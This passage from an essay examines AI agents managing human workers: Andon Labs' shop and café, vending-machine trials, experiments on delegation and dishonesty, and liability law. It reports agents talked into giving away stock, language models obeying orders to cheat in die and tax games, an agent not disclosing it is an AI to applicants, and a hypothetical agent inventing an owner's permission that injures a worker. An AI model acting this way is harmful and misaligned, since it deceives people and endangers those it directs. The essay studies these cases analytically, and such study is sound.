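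One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that working at the shop was "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". Few gig workers would describe dispatch software this way. The employee worried more about the shop's failure to make money.

In its first weeks, Luna spent about $15,000 on stock and made $2,000 in sales, the founders told Good Morning America. After five months, the shop's balance had fallen to $61,186, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026). Ifeng also reports Petersson's view that lenient management and poor commercial judgement may both have contributed. Rent may have mattered more than either. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* puts the rent at $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. If the lab charged this to Luna's budget, it would account for nearly all of the $38,814 fall.

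### The dismissal

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring the person it later recommended dismissing. Under the handbook's rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. At that rate, an employee would be late three times in about four shifts, so even someone who worked one day a week would have reached the threshold for a warning within a month.

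Luna didn't apply the rule because the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory, Andon Labs told Inc. in a report carried as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna formally logged only six of the 17 late arrivals, according to TechFeed's Japanese summary of an article in The Decoder. On one shift, the employee, working alone, opened the shop 68 minutes late. The employee had also bought snacks with the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

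LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), a commentary on TIME's coverage, adds that Luna replied "no worries" to all 27 late arrivals by its staff. A gig platform would probably have enforced the same lateness policy automatically, because code that counts late arrivals runs every time, whereas Luna had to remember to consult the policy document.

The manager forgot the policy, which protected the employee for a while but made the eventual dismissal harder to predict. Someone who hears "no worries" after arriving late has good reason to think lateness is tolerated. Rahman's freelancers couldn't predict their scores because the platform kept the criteria secret, whereas at Andon Market the manager's replies contradicted the written criteria.

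The dismissal took place in July, and Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, reported it in TIME on 14 August. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* and the reports by Ifeng, The Next Web and Pirate Wires agree on the main order of events:

| What happened | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit" | Andon Labs |
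| Reviewed the handbook and proposed a formal warning | Luna |
| Told Luna that earlier warnings had not worked | Andon Labs |
| Recommended dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewed the recommendation and accepted it | Andon Labs |
| Told the employee | Andon Labs |

Luna recommended dismissal, but people made the decision. They chose when to raise the matter, asked a question that hinted at an answer, and supplied the fact that led Luna to propose dismissal instead of a warning. They could also have rejected the recommendation. Luna advised giving the news in a conversation, so a person had to deliver it.

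Andon Labs called the event "Luna's decision to fire the employee" and said that, as far as it knew, it was the first time an AI boss had fired a human. It also acknowledged that it "had to remind her to act". In the lab's defence, nobody ordered Luna to recommend dismissal, and Luna could have kept to its proposal of a warning. But Luna had let the lateness continue for weeks, so the employee would probably have kept the job longer if the lab had not stepped in. Petersson thinks a human manager would have fired the employee much sooner than Luna did.

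The reports conflict on what Luna had done before the lab's prompt. The Next Web and Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* both describe months of escalating warnings and extra training. Those accounts are hard to reconcile with 27 replies of "no worries", or with the fact that Luna proposed a formal warning as the next step. The earlier warnings may have been informal reminders. Ifeng reports that the lab's staff had spoken to the employee several times in person, so people were doing some of the managing before they asked Luna for a decision.

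Luna's leniency is also a problem for the simplest version of the argument about goals, because an agent pursuing only profit would not have excused an employee who opened the shop more than an hour late. Here, the model's agreeable manner or its poor memory influenced how it treated staff more than its goal did.

That may change with newer models. When Andon Labs replayed the scenario with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, and weaker ones were more hesitant. If the replays included the lab's prompts, they tested only whether a model recommends dismissal when asked, not whether it notices the problem by itself. Petersson told Inc. that developers are increasingly training models "to be more ruthless and follow goals", and warned that giving such models the power to fire people might lead to a future that humans don't want.

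### How much can one shop show?

The shop had very few staff. Fortune (2026) mentions two full-time workers. The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires worked part time and was one of three employees before the dismissal. One dismissal is too little evidence to tell how often AI managers would recommend firing people, or whether they would treat different employees consistently.

Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay. In its launch post, the lab wrote that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", and added, "For now." This protection is sensible, but it means the shop is not a test of several findings from gig work, because Luna could not lower someone's pay to the least they would accept or leave them unpaid while they waited for customers.

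The lab can also intervene at any time. Petersson said it would step in over an illegal or unethical decision and did not consider the dismissal one. But the lab had already intervened by prompting Luna to review the employee. An ordinary owner with ten shops might never notice that an AI manager had lost its handbook.

The lab's interest in publicity is another reason for caution. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the lab. The lab also has a position to defend. Its Y Combinator profile, *Andon Labs*, advertises organisations that run without people in the loop and calls the safety that people provide "a mirage". The dismissal fits that view poorly, because people had to start and finish the process. The lab's account is more credible because it was willing to publish this.

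The lab had probably also upgraded Luna's model between April and the dismissal. The Next Web names Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind the dismissal, but The Star and TechFeed both name Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic has since released stronger models. The scheduling errors of the first week are therefore a poor guide to what an agent would do now, although the handbook went missing months later.

### The café in Stockholm

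In April, Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm managed by an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini. AP's *The barista is human* reports that people make the coffee and serve customers while Mona oversees nearly everything else. To hire a barista, Mona advertised the job, screened applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers without help. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection, according to Fortune.

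PC Gamer reports that Mona often messaged baristas on Slack, a workplace chat service, when they were off duty. An agent has no working hours, but a barista who gets a message at night has to read it or worry about ignoring it. This fits the prediction that workers will bear burdens the agent's goal leaves out, though many human managers also send messages at night. A rule that holds messages until the next shift would solve the problem.

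Most of Mona's other mistakes came from not knowing the café. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. When the baristas pointed this out, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to a post by the lab quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). On some days it forgot to order bread, so there were no sandwiches to sell.

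The staff displayed the strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the "Hall of Shame". Gig workers who joke about an app usually do so in private forums, because the platform can penalize them. The baristas apparently felt safe enough to mock their manager openly.

The baristas also had knowledge that Mona lacked. In the principal-agent model, a worker can use such knowledge to do less work or get more pay, but the baristas used some of theirs to prevent mistakes. They might have been less helpful if Mona had paid them per sandwich and blamed them for the missing bread. Outsiders had less choice about taking part, and Willison criticises the lab for burdening them with its experiments.

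### Talking an agent into bad decisions

Before the shop, Andon Labs used AI agents to run vending machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven, mostly in the offices of AI companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, suppliers and prices. Customers could send requests on Slack, so they had plenty of chances to persuade the agents.

The best-known trial was Project Vend, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. Anthropic recounts that one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, which started a run of orders for what Claudius called "specialty metal items". Staff talked Claudius into selling the cubes at a loss. Claudius also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

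For the second phase, Anthropic switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, revised the instructions and added tools. Claudius became much better at finding goods and pricing them at a profit, and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. But Anthropic found that the "same eagerness to please" still made it easy to exploit.

Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent running a machine in their newsroom into giving away its entire stock and a PlayStation, according to Saporiti in *Andon Market, the shop run by an artificial intelligence*. They were trying to break it, so the trial shows what determined people can do rather than what ordinary customers would do.

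Persistence helps because asking again takes almost no effort. If an agent wrongly grants one request in 20, and each attempt is independent, asking 20 times raises the chance of succeeding at least once from 5 per cent to 64 per cent. A human shopkeeper would soon lose patience. An agent could have the same protection if it kept and consulted a record of refused requests, or if a person had to approve any discount above a set amount.

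These trials support the prediction that people will persuade AI managers to change their decisions, but the people who succeeded were customers and reporters who wanted goods and had no job to lose. An employee who tries the same thing risks annoying whoever reviews the agent's decisions. At Andon Market, the late employee apparently had no need to persuade Luna, because it excused lateness anyway. In the clearest case of someone changing Luna's decision about a member of staff, the lab itself intervened and turned a proposed warning into a dismissal.

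## How do people behave under an AI manager, and when they act through one?

Andon Labs put only a few employees under AI managers, and we don't know how the same people would have behaved under a human manager. Experiments can estimate the difference by randomly assigning people to human or AI managers. The early experiments used old language models or simpler software, so they are better evidence of how people react to the idea of an AI manager than of how current agents would affect them.

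### The same treatment under two labels

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, relies mainly on two papers to describe how workers respond to generative AI managers. One of them, *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024), did not use generative AI. Dong and colleagues hired 504 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to take a 100-question personality test lasting about 15 minutes. They told 266 people that an algorithm would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and the other 238 that a researcher would. Those who passed this check would get a $1.30 bonus. The algorithm was a short script, and the researcher applied the same statistical checks, such as whether someone had given nearly the same answer to every question.

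The label made no measurable difference to effort. About 63.9 per cent of people under the algorithm took the test seriously, compared with 64.3 per cent under the researcher. By the paper's calculation, these results were about 26 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. The next day, 363 people returned for their results, and the researchers deliberately gave half of them the wrong verdict. People who had taken the test seriously but lost the bonus thought this was unfair, but no more unfair when an algorithm had judged them than when a researcher had.

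Dong and colleagues also surveyed 488 people in the UK, of whom 66 per cent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues see a gap between these attitudes and people's behaviour. But the survey asked about losing a human manager altogether, and a worker could reasonably object to that without minding the experiment's single verdict on one questionnaire.

*Algorithmic management diminishes status* (Jago, Raveendhran and colleagues, 2024) did find a difference in how respected people felt. All five studies were preregistered, meaning the researchers published their plans before collecting data. In one, 229 full-time workers expected others to see them as lower in status if an algorithm replaced their boss. Other studies in the paper traced this to a belief that algorithms manage only simple jobs.

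Only the last study used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, which was far weaker than current models. About 200 participants suggested a name for a coffee shop, read a few sentences of feedback, tried again and received a score out of 50. GPT-3 wrote all the feedback, but the researchers told half the participants that a person was managing them.

Afterwards, participants rated how much status they had in the company's eyes on a seven-point scale. The average was 3.63 among those who believed their manager was a person and 3.17 among those who believed it was an algorithm. The label had a modest effect. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random member of the "person" group would give a higher rating than a random member of the "algorithm" group about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the label made no difference.

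Before the task, people also trusted the algorithm less than the supposed person. Afterwards, this difference was no longer significant, but the change in the gap was small enough to be chance, so this is only weak evidence that experience reduces distrust.

One paper measured effort and fairness and the other measured status, so their results don't conflict. But both kept the manager's behaviour the same and changed only the label, so they can't show how people respond when an agent chooses its own tactics. They do suggest a motive for concealment, because if workers feel more respected when they think their manager is human, an agent gains by not mentioning that it is an AI. Luna didn't mention it to some job applicants.

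Experiments published in 2026 tested other labels instead of repeating these studies with newer models. *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers* (Cui and Yasseri, 2026) put teams of three under a human or AI manager who picked the best performer. The manager was presented as male, female or neither, and the study found that people's gender bias carried over to the AI. In the first experiment of *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), participants rated an AI manager before and after it gave one of them an award. The researchers had picked the winner at random, so participants were again reacting to a description of a manager, not to its judgement.

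People may also find it easier to deceive a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a study by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as with another person. An AI manager might therefore receive more false reports than a human one, even from workers who don't resent it.

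### Lower pay without complaint

In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) gave the managers real control over pay. They hired 382 players of Minecraft, a video game in which people gather materials and build things. Each player had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated the player as beginner (no pay), intermediate (20 cents) or advanced (50 cents).

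Some players had a skilled human player as their manager, and in one group that manager also received an AI's recommendation. Others had one of two AI managers. One followed rules about how fast a player progressed and the other had learned from people's ratings of game videos, but neither was a language model.

| Manager | Average pay per round | Rated beginner | Rated advanced | Fairness and motivation, compared with human manager |
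|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 29 cents | 23% | 46% | – |
| Human with AI advice | 26 cents | 17% | 31% | No significant difference |
| AI following rules | 18 cents | 11% | 1% | No significant difference |
| AI trained on video ratings | 11 cents | 47% | 1% | Both lower |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 per cent less than human managers, yet players thought it just as fair and stayed just as motivated. Dong and colleagues think a harsh rating provokes less anger when it comes from a machine, because people see machines as impartial and without intentions. They warn that this could allow "silent exploitation".

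The ratings suggest a simpler explanation for part of the result. Before starting, 61 per cent of the players described themselves as intermediate, and the rule-based AI gave that rating 88 per cent of the time. It differed from human managers most clearly in that it rarely rated players above their own assessment. It did not rate them below it significantly more often than human managers did. A player who expects 20 cents and gets it has no reason to complain unless he learns that a human manager might have paid him 50, and the players couldn't talk to one another. Uber drivers face the same problem when they can see the pay for a trip but not what others would get for it.

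The AI that did provoke a reaction had rated nearly half the players as beginners and paid those players nothing. But expectations can't explain everything, because players' sense of fairness depended heavily on whether the rating matched their own view under human managers, but less so under the rule-based AI.

When a human manager made the final decision after seeing the rule-based AI's advice, pay rose from 18 cents to 26, most of the way back to the level under human managers alone. This is encouraging for human review, although a supervisor under pressure to cut costs might follow the software's advice more often than these players did.

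### What a short experiment leaves out

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan argue that experiments on Mechanical Turk avoid two common errors. People who only imagine an AI manager tend to overstate how much they would dislike it, because they predict their own feelings badly. Employees who already have one may overstate their satisfaction, because they fear for their jobs. Mechanical Turk is also a real labour market. Judging by the monitoring experiments described earlier, $1.30 was the average pay there for about 15 minutes' work.

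But someone who loses a $1.30 bonus can move on to the next task, while a courier who loses her account may not be able to pay her rent. Dependence on the work could change the results in either direction. Fear of dismissal might keep people quiet for longer than a 40-minute Minecraft experiment can show. Months of low pay, however, would give them more reason to resist, and more time to compare earnings and learn to game the system. Rahman's freelancers responded to the same secret score in different ways, depending partly on how much they relied on the platform. An experiment on people who don't rely on the work could miss such differences.

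Companies can run more realistic tests. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly split 647 customer-service workers into two groups for 17 days, according to *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). 302 workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The experiment covered 680,676 chats. Workers earned the same for a suitable chat whether they or the agent handled it.

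These people supervised the AI, so the results don't show how workers behave under one. A company could use the same method to test that, by randomly giving some shops an AI manager for several months and comparing pay, resignations and disputes with those in shops under human managers.

### Copies of real managers

An AI manager can also be a copy of a particular person, trained on their messages and past decisions. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, released an AI avatar of himself in 2021, and the video-call company Zoom has tried digital stand-ins for meetings. Help from AI appeals to busy managers. In the BBC's *Would having an AI boss be better than your current human one?*, Hannu Rauma, who manages 83 people in Vancouver, says that using AI to help him has "added years to my life".

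For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers invented stories about offices where AI copies of managers were common. The participants imagined the copies attending meetings, passing information between levels of the company, doing routine tasks and giving a manager's guidance to more people.

Both managers and workers worried about who would be accountable and whether anyone would still need them. They also expected less trust and less informal contact. They were predicting how an imagined workplace would be, so they may have been too gloomy, for the reason Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan give.

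Workers may treat a copy's words as a promise from a person they know, which was not a problem with Luna. If a copy approves a day off and the manager never sees the message, the manager could reasonably mark the worker absent even though she had good reason to think the manager had agreed. A rule about which decisions a copy may make would help, but only if workers know it too.

### Accountable without authority

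Workplace software already leaves people answerable for decisions they didn't make. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers for about 90 minutes each and identified three roles that AI played in their jobs.

| Role of the AI | Workers interviewed | How decisions were made | What workers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 6 doctors | Software made suggestions and the doctor decided | Warnings about when the software might be wrong |
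| Arbiter | 5 bank and loan staff | Software approved or refused loans and staff told the customer | Reasons they could pass on, and a way to correct mistakes |
| Manager | 5 people in various jobs | Software assigned work or made a recommendation that people were expected to follow | A way to question patterns, such as who always got the best tasks |

The doctors had both the authority to decide and responsibility for the result, while the bank staff had only the responsibility. One banker said of customers, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, only one of whom got a loan, and he couldn't explain why. Other staff knew that a customer's bankruptcy had followed a natural disaster or a medical problem, but had little way to enter that information into the software.

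Lee, Lee and Mutlu call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry". They cite another 2026 study, by Özdemir, Alizadeh and colleagues, that found a similar problem among frontline supervisors. The employee at Andon Market experienced a version of it when Luna was offline, because they had to face customers but had no authority to take their money.

This gives some support to the prediction that blame will fall on the nearest person, although explaining a refusal to an angry customer is different from being legally responsible for it. The evidence comes mainly from the bank staff, who worked alongside the software rather than under it.

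The evidence about AI as a manager is thinner. Of the five people in that group, two crew members at a chain and a supply-chain analyst used scheduling software, while a recruiting director and a marketing manager used decision-support software. None described an agent like Luna that hired people and chose its own means to a goal. The interviews are also older than the paper. The researchers published other results from them in 2024. Because each role corresponded to one field of work, some of the differences may come from the fields, such as banking or medicine, rather than from the AI's role.

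Even so, two observations from this group apply to AI agents. One crew member said that staff followed the schedule for a while after someone came to check, then went back to what they preferred. This resembles gig workers' resistance, but these staff were checked on by a person, while a gig platform's software records every refused task.

The recruiting director said that anyone who disagreed with a recommendation had to explain why to the team, but anyone who agreed did not. A company that wants people to review an AI agent's decisions could correct this by asking reviewers for their reasons whether they approve or reject a decision. Otherwise, busy or unsure reviewers will tend to approve whatever the agent proposes.

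### Giving orders through a machine

The person who gives an AI agent its goal may also behave differently from someone who does the work or gives orders to a human. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, using a game in which participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report earned 35 cents, and reporting a six every time earned the maximum of 60.

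In one study of 597 participants, some reported die rolls themselves. The others had a simple program report the rolls and instructed it in one of three ways.

| Method | What participants did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | About 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Training data | Chose one of three sets of example reports | About 50% |
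| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were nearly the same. Köbis and colleagues argue that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as cheats. Turning a dial towards profit lets people leave the method to the machine, without spelling out the lie as they would have to in a rule that reports a one as a six.

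The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. The dial had seven settings, and only the one at the "accuracy" end counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have counted as honest about 14 per cent of the time. But the result also held when the researchers looked at the size of the reported rolls, and people who used the dial or the training data were more likely to choose the most dishonest option.

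The owner in the earlier parcel example could do the same, by setting a profit goal and never asking how the agent met it.

People usually instruct AI agents in words, though, and those results were less alarming. In another study, 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a language model. They said about 25 per cent of their instructions asked for cheating, much the same as with written rules, and they did not ask the model to cheat significantly more than the human. In a similar experiment about declaring income for tax, people wanted models to declare 82.9 per cent of it and humans 85.0 per cent. An owner who writes detailed instructions may therefore behave much as he would with an employee, and the greater risk comes when he sets only a target.

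The larger difference was in how often human agents and language models obeyed. When told to cheat as much as possible, human agents complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, even though refusing cost them money. Language models complied about 60 per cent of the time in the tax experiment and 95 per cent in the die game.

If an owner gave 20 such orders, people would carry out 8 and the models 19, at the highest of these rates. If delegating to a model were so easy that the owner gave twice as many orders, the models would carry out 38, even though the owner was no more dishonest than before.

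The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old, and newer models varied greatly in how readily they broke rules in the tests described earlier. A specific ban on misreporting die rolls restrained the models more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity, and it worked best at the end of the user's message. This method may still be relevant, but a dishonest owner has no reason to add such a ban, so the developer or platform would have to.

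The stakes were also tiny. A real business could gain far more than 25 cents by cheating, but it could also face lawsuits and lose customers, so we can't infer from these rates how often owners would use agents dishonestly. However, *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that people became more cooperative when artificial agents acted for them in a game about a shared risk. The temptation to delegate selfish acts is also older than AI. The same paper cites an experiment in which people who could choose a human agent to divide money for them tended to pick the one who would give away the least.

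Owners may also check an agent's work less carefully if they think of it as a colleague. In research with about 1,200 managers and executives, Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at Boston Consulting Group gave managers identical documents and varied only the stated author. According to HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, managers reviewed an AI's work less carefully when they regarded it as a coworker rather than software. A company that gives an agent a name and a job title may therefore miss more of its mistakes.

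Workers who receive instructions from an AI agent can still refuse them. *Unraveling Human-AI Teaming* (2025) cites an experiment by Lanz, Briker and Gerpott that found employees less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. But workers can refuse an instruction on ethical grounds only if they recognise it as unethical, which is harder when an agent hides a job's purpose.

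## Who is answerable when an AI agent directs a worker?

For years, Uber maintained that its British drivers did not work for it. It said that a Dutch company supplied the app, a London subsidiary acted as the drivers' booking agent, and each driver made a separate contract with each passenger. Uber's standard terms supported this account. If the courts had accepted it, Uber would not have owed drivers the minimum wage or paid holiday.

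Two drivers challenged it, and in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021) all six UK Supreme Court judges agreed that they were "workers". In British law this category covers employees and self-employed people who personally do work for a business that is more than just their customer.

The court did not treat the written terms as its starting point. Employment law protects people who have little say over their pay and conditions, and if the wording were decisive, a company could remove that protection by drafting a contract. The judges looked instead at how Uber controlled the work:

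- Uber set the fare, and therefore the driver's pay.
- Uber imposed the terms, and drivers had no say in them.
- The app logged drivers off for ten minutes if they refused or cancelled too many trips.
- Uber warned drivers whose ratings fell too low, and eventually dropped those who did not improve.
- Uber restricted contact between drivers and passengers, so drivers could not build up customers of their own.

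Drivers could choose their hours, but in practice they could earn more only by working longer.

The app logged drivers off automatically, but the court treated this as a penalty imposed by Uber. By the same reasoning, a company whose AI agent sets pay, rejects work and drops workers should not escape responsibility on the grounds that the agent made those decisions. The comparison isn't exact, because Uber's staff wrote the rules the app applied, while an AI agent may come up with its own.

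Courts elsewhere have disagreed about Uber. According to JURIST's commentary, an Amsterdam appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in January 2026, and France's top court reversed its earlier position in July 2025 after Uber changed its app. Binns and colleagues report that even in Britain, Uber complied only partly and still doesn't pay drivers for time spent waiting.

The control test also suits steady work better than single errands. The JURIST commentary argues that the case for employment gets stronger as an algorithm specifies a task more exactly. But the Uber drivers also depended on the company. Someone who does one $25 job for an AI agent, and can ignore its next offer without penalty, has a much weaker claim to employment than someone who works for it every day at a price it sets.

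### The photograph case

Suppose a property firm asks an AI agent for photographs of a disused warehouse. A software company runs the agent, using a language model from another developer. The agent offers $25 for the job on a marketplace, and a worker called Dana accepts. She asks whether she may go inside. The agent has no information about this, but replies that the owner has agreed. Nobody at the firm reads the messages. Dana climbs through a gap in the fence, falls through a rotten floor and breaks her leg, and the owner accuses her of trespassing.

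The property firm should at least have to pay the $25. It gave the agent a goal, an account and a budget, so a court could treat the agent's offer as the firm's own. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply existing frameworks such as agency law and product liability, because software can't pay damages or appear in court.

Responsibility for Dana's injury is harder to settle. If she were the firm's employee, the firm would owe her a safe system of work and would remain responsible even if it left the arrangements to someone else. One errand probably doesn't make her an employee, in which case she would have to prove negligence, meaning that the firm owed her a duty of care, breached it, and caused an injury it could have foreseen. The firm could reply that it only asked for photographs and never expected the agent to invent permission. But it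 could have foreseen that the request would send someone to the site, and a disused warehouse is obviously dangerous.

Dana would have another claim if one of the firm's employees had carelessly given her the false assurance. Employers are usually liable for wrongs that employees commit at work, under the rule of vicarious liability. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026), by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers, examines how this rule applies to AI. The rule makes one person liable for another person's wrong, and AI is not a person, as Mandagere (2026) explains in *You could be liable for not using AI*. Dana therefore lacks this claim because the firm replaced an employee with software.

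Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that the Taskforce also concluded that a business can't avoid responsibility just because a chatbot produced the false information. Dana may therefore be able to argue instead that the assurance was the firm's own statement. The Taskforce's view is not binding, although judges have adopted some of its earlier statements.

The software company could itself be negligent. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the fault may lie in human decisions about design, testing and deployment. Researchers have repeatedly found agents that invent facts when they lack information, so the company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen this. Dana would still have to show what a careful company would have done differently, which is difficult without access to the company's tests. A&O Shearman's *AI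 liability* calls such companies the "squeezed middle", because they may be liable to people like Dana but unable to recover the money from the model's developer.

From 9 December 2026, the EU will apply strict product liability to newly released AI products, so an injured person won't have to prove negligence. Dana would still need to show that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her fall. No American jurisdiction has such a rule for AI, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

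The model's developer is less directly connected to the accident, and the Taskforce considers developers of general-purpose models unlikely to be liable for harm they could not foresee. Dana would have a stronger case against the developer if the developer's own tests had shown the model inventing permissions. The developer could respond that it had followed accepted industry practice.

The marketplace has a stronger defence than Uber had, because the customer or its agent chooses the worker and approves the payment on a site like RentAHuman. Marketplaces also disclaim responsibility in their terms. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* classifies workers as independent contractors, not employees of the customer or the site. AI Agent Store's *Terms of Service* describe the operator of a task marketplace as acting "solely as a technology platform", which is close to Uber's failed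 argument. This wording would not settle a British employment claim, but a site that really leaves prices and selection to its customers has a better case. Dana could claim that the marketplace should have screened out dangerous jobs, but a request for photographs of a warehouse looks harmless.

Dana may also share the blame for her injury, since she climbed through a fence. Pinsent Masons notes that in England this could reduce her compensation but not eliminate it. Under the strictest American rule, a victim with any share of the fault gets nothing. Dana also has the clearest liability to the owner, for trespass, even though she knew the least about the arrangement. An honest mistake about permission is generally no defence in English or American civil law.

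### When the errand is part of a crime

Suppose the firm's manager wanted the photographs to plan a burglary. Under an old principle of criminal law, that of the innocent agent, someone who uses an unknowing person to commit a crime is guilty of it. Krook's *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites the English case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She passed it to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder, but his wife was not. The manager would likewise be guilty, and Dana would be innocent unless she knew the essential facts or had deliberately avoided learning them.

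The principle fails if the manager wanted only photographs and the agent itself decided to arrange a burglary. Neither the manager nor the developer then had criminal intent, and the agent can't have any in law. If Dana knew nothing either, nobody is guilty of the burglary.

Krook sets out five scenarios under UK law, each with a user, an AI agent, a developer and a hired worker. Across the 20 combinations of scenario and party, he finds clear liability in one, possible liability in ten and none in nine. This count exaggerates the gap in liability, because five of the 20 are for the agent, which nobody could prosecute. A gap remains where the user's goal was lawful or the user is anonymous. If the user is anonymous, the worker may be the only person the police can find, which gives the police a reason to look for a charge that fits.

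An agent can also keep workers innocent by giving each one too little information to recognise the crime. The JURIST commentary describes a hypothetical stalker whose agent pays one person to note when someone leaves a building, another to photograph an address, and a third to record which car is parked outside. None of them follows anyone, and only the agent and the stalker have all the information. The stalker's intent is clear, but investigators would have to connect the errands to establish it.

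Krook's proposed reforms include strict liability for both users and workers where the risks of agents are common knowledge. He also thinks courts may eventually require workers to check suspicious instructions. A duty to question a large, unexplained bank transfer seems reasonable, but a wider duty would burden the people with the least information. Someone earning $25 can't investigate a customer whose name the site doesn't show.

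### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the person who takes the blame in a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. No instrument in the control room directly showed the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

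In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own safety features, which would probably have stopped it in time. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash. A prosecutor found Uber not criminally liable, as Wamsley reported in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

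Elish is writing about how the public assigns blame, not about legal liability, and does not think every accident follows this pattern. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the public blamed the manufacturer. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had already traced them to the software after months of work.

Dana would be in a similar position to the safety driver, because she is the person the owner found in the building. But she also has the agent's written assurance, if the marketplace lets her keep it. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that regulators should rely on records made automatically at the time, because an agent's later explanation of its behaviour is unreliable. So a saved message would help Dana more than asking the agent why it sent her inside.

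Nguyen and colleagues tested whom people blame when they can't blame the AI. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four cases, such as a leaked manuscript or deleted business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company deploying the AI and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

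About 36 per cent of participants blamed the AI in at least one case, giving it some blame in 97 verdicts. When participants could no longer blame the AI, the victim, the user or both received some of that blame in 71 of these verdicts. Much of this was a proportional rise in everyone's share. The researchers could correct for this in 95 verdicts, and in 26 of those the victim or user still received extra blame, including 13 in which the victim did.

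That is modest support for the prediction that blame will fall on the nearest person. None of the four cases involved a worker hired by an AI agent, and most participants did not single out the victim. But a shift in blame can cost a victim a lot. Two participants began with the same verdict on the leaked manuscript: 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the deployer, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. One then moved the AI's whole share to the deployer, while the other gave more to the victim and the user. For an invented loss of $100,000, with each party responsible for its own share, their final verdicts would mean:

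| | AI's share goes to the deployer | More goes to the victim and user |
|---|---|---|
| Victim bears | $10,000 | $25,000 |
| Deployer pays | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| User pays | $35,000 | $45,000 |

If the user has no money, the victim collects $55,000 under one verdict and $30,000 under the other.

### The case for existing agency law

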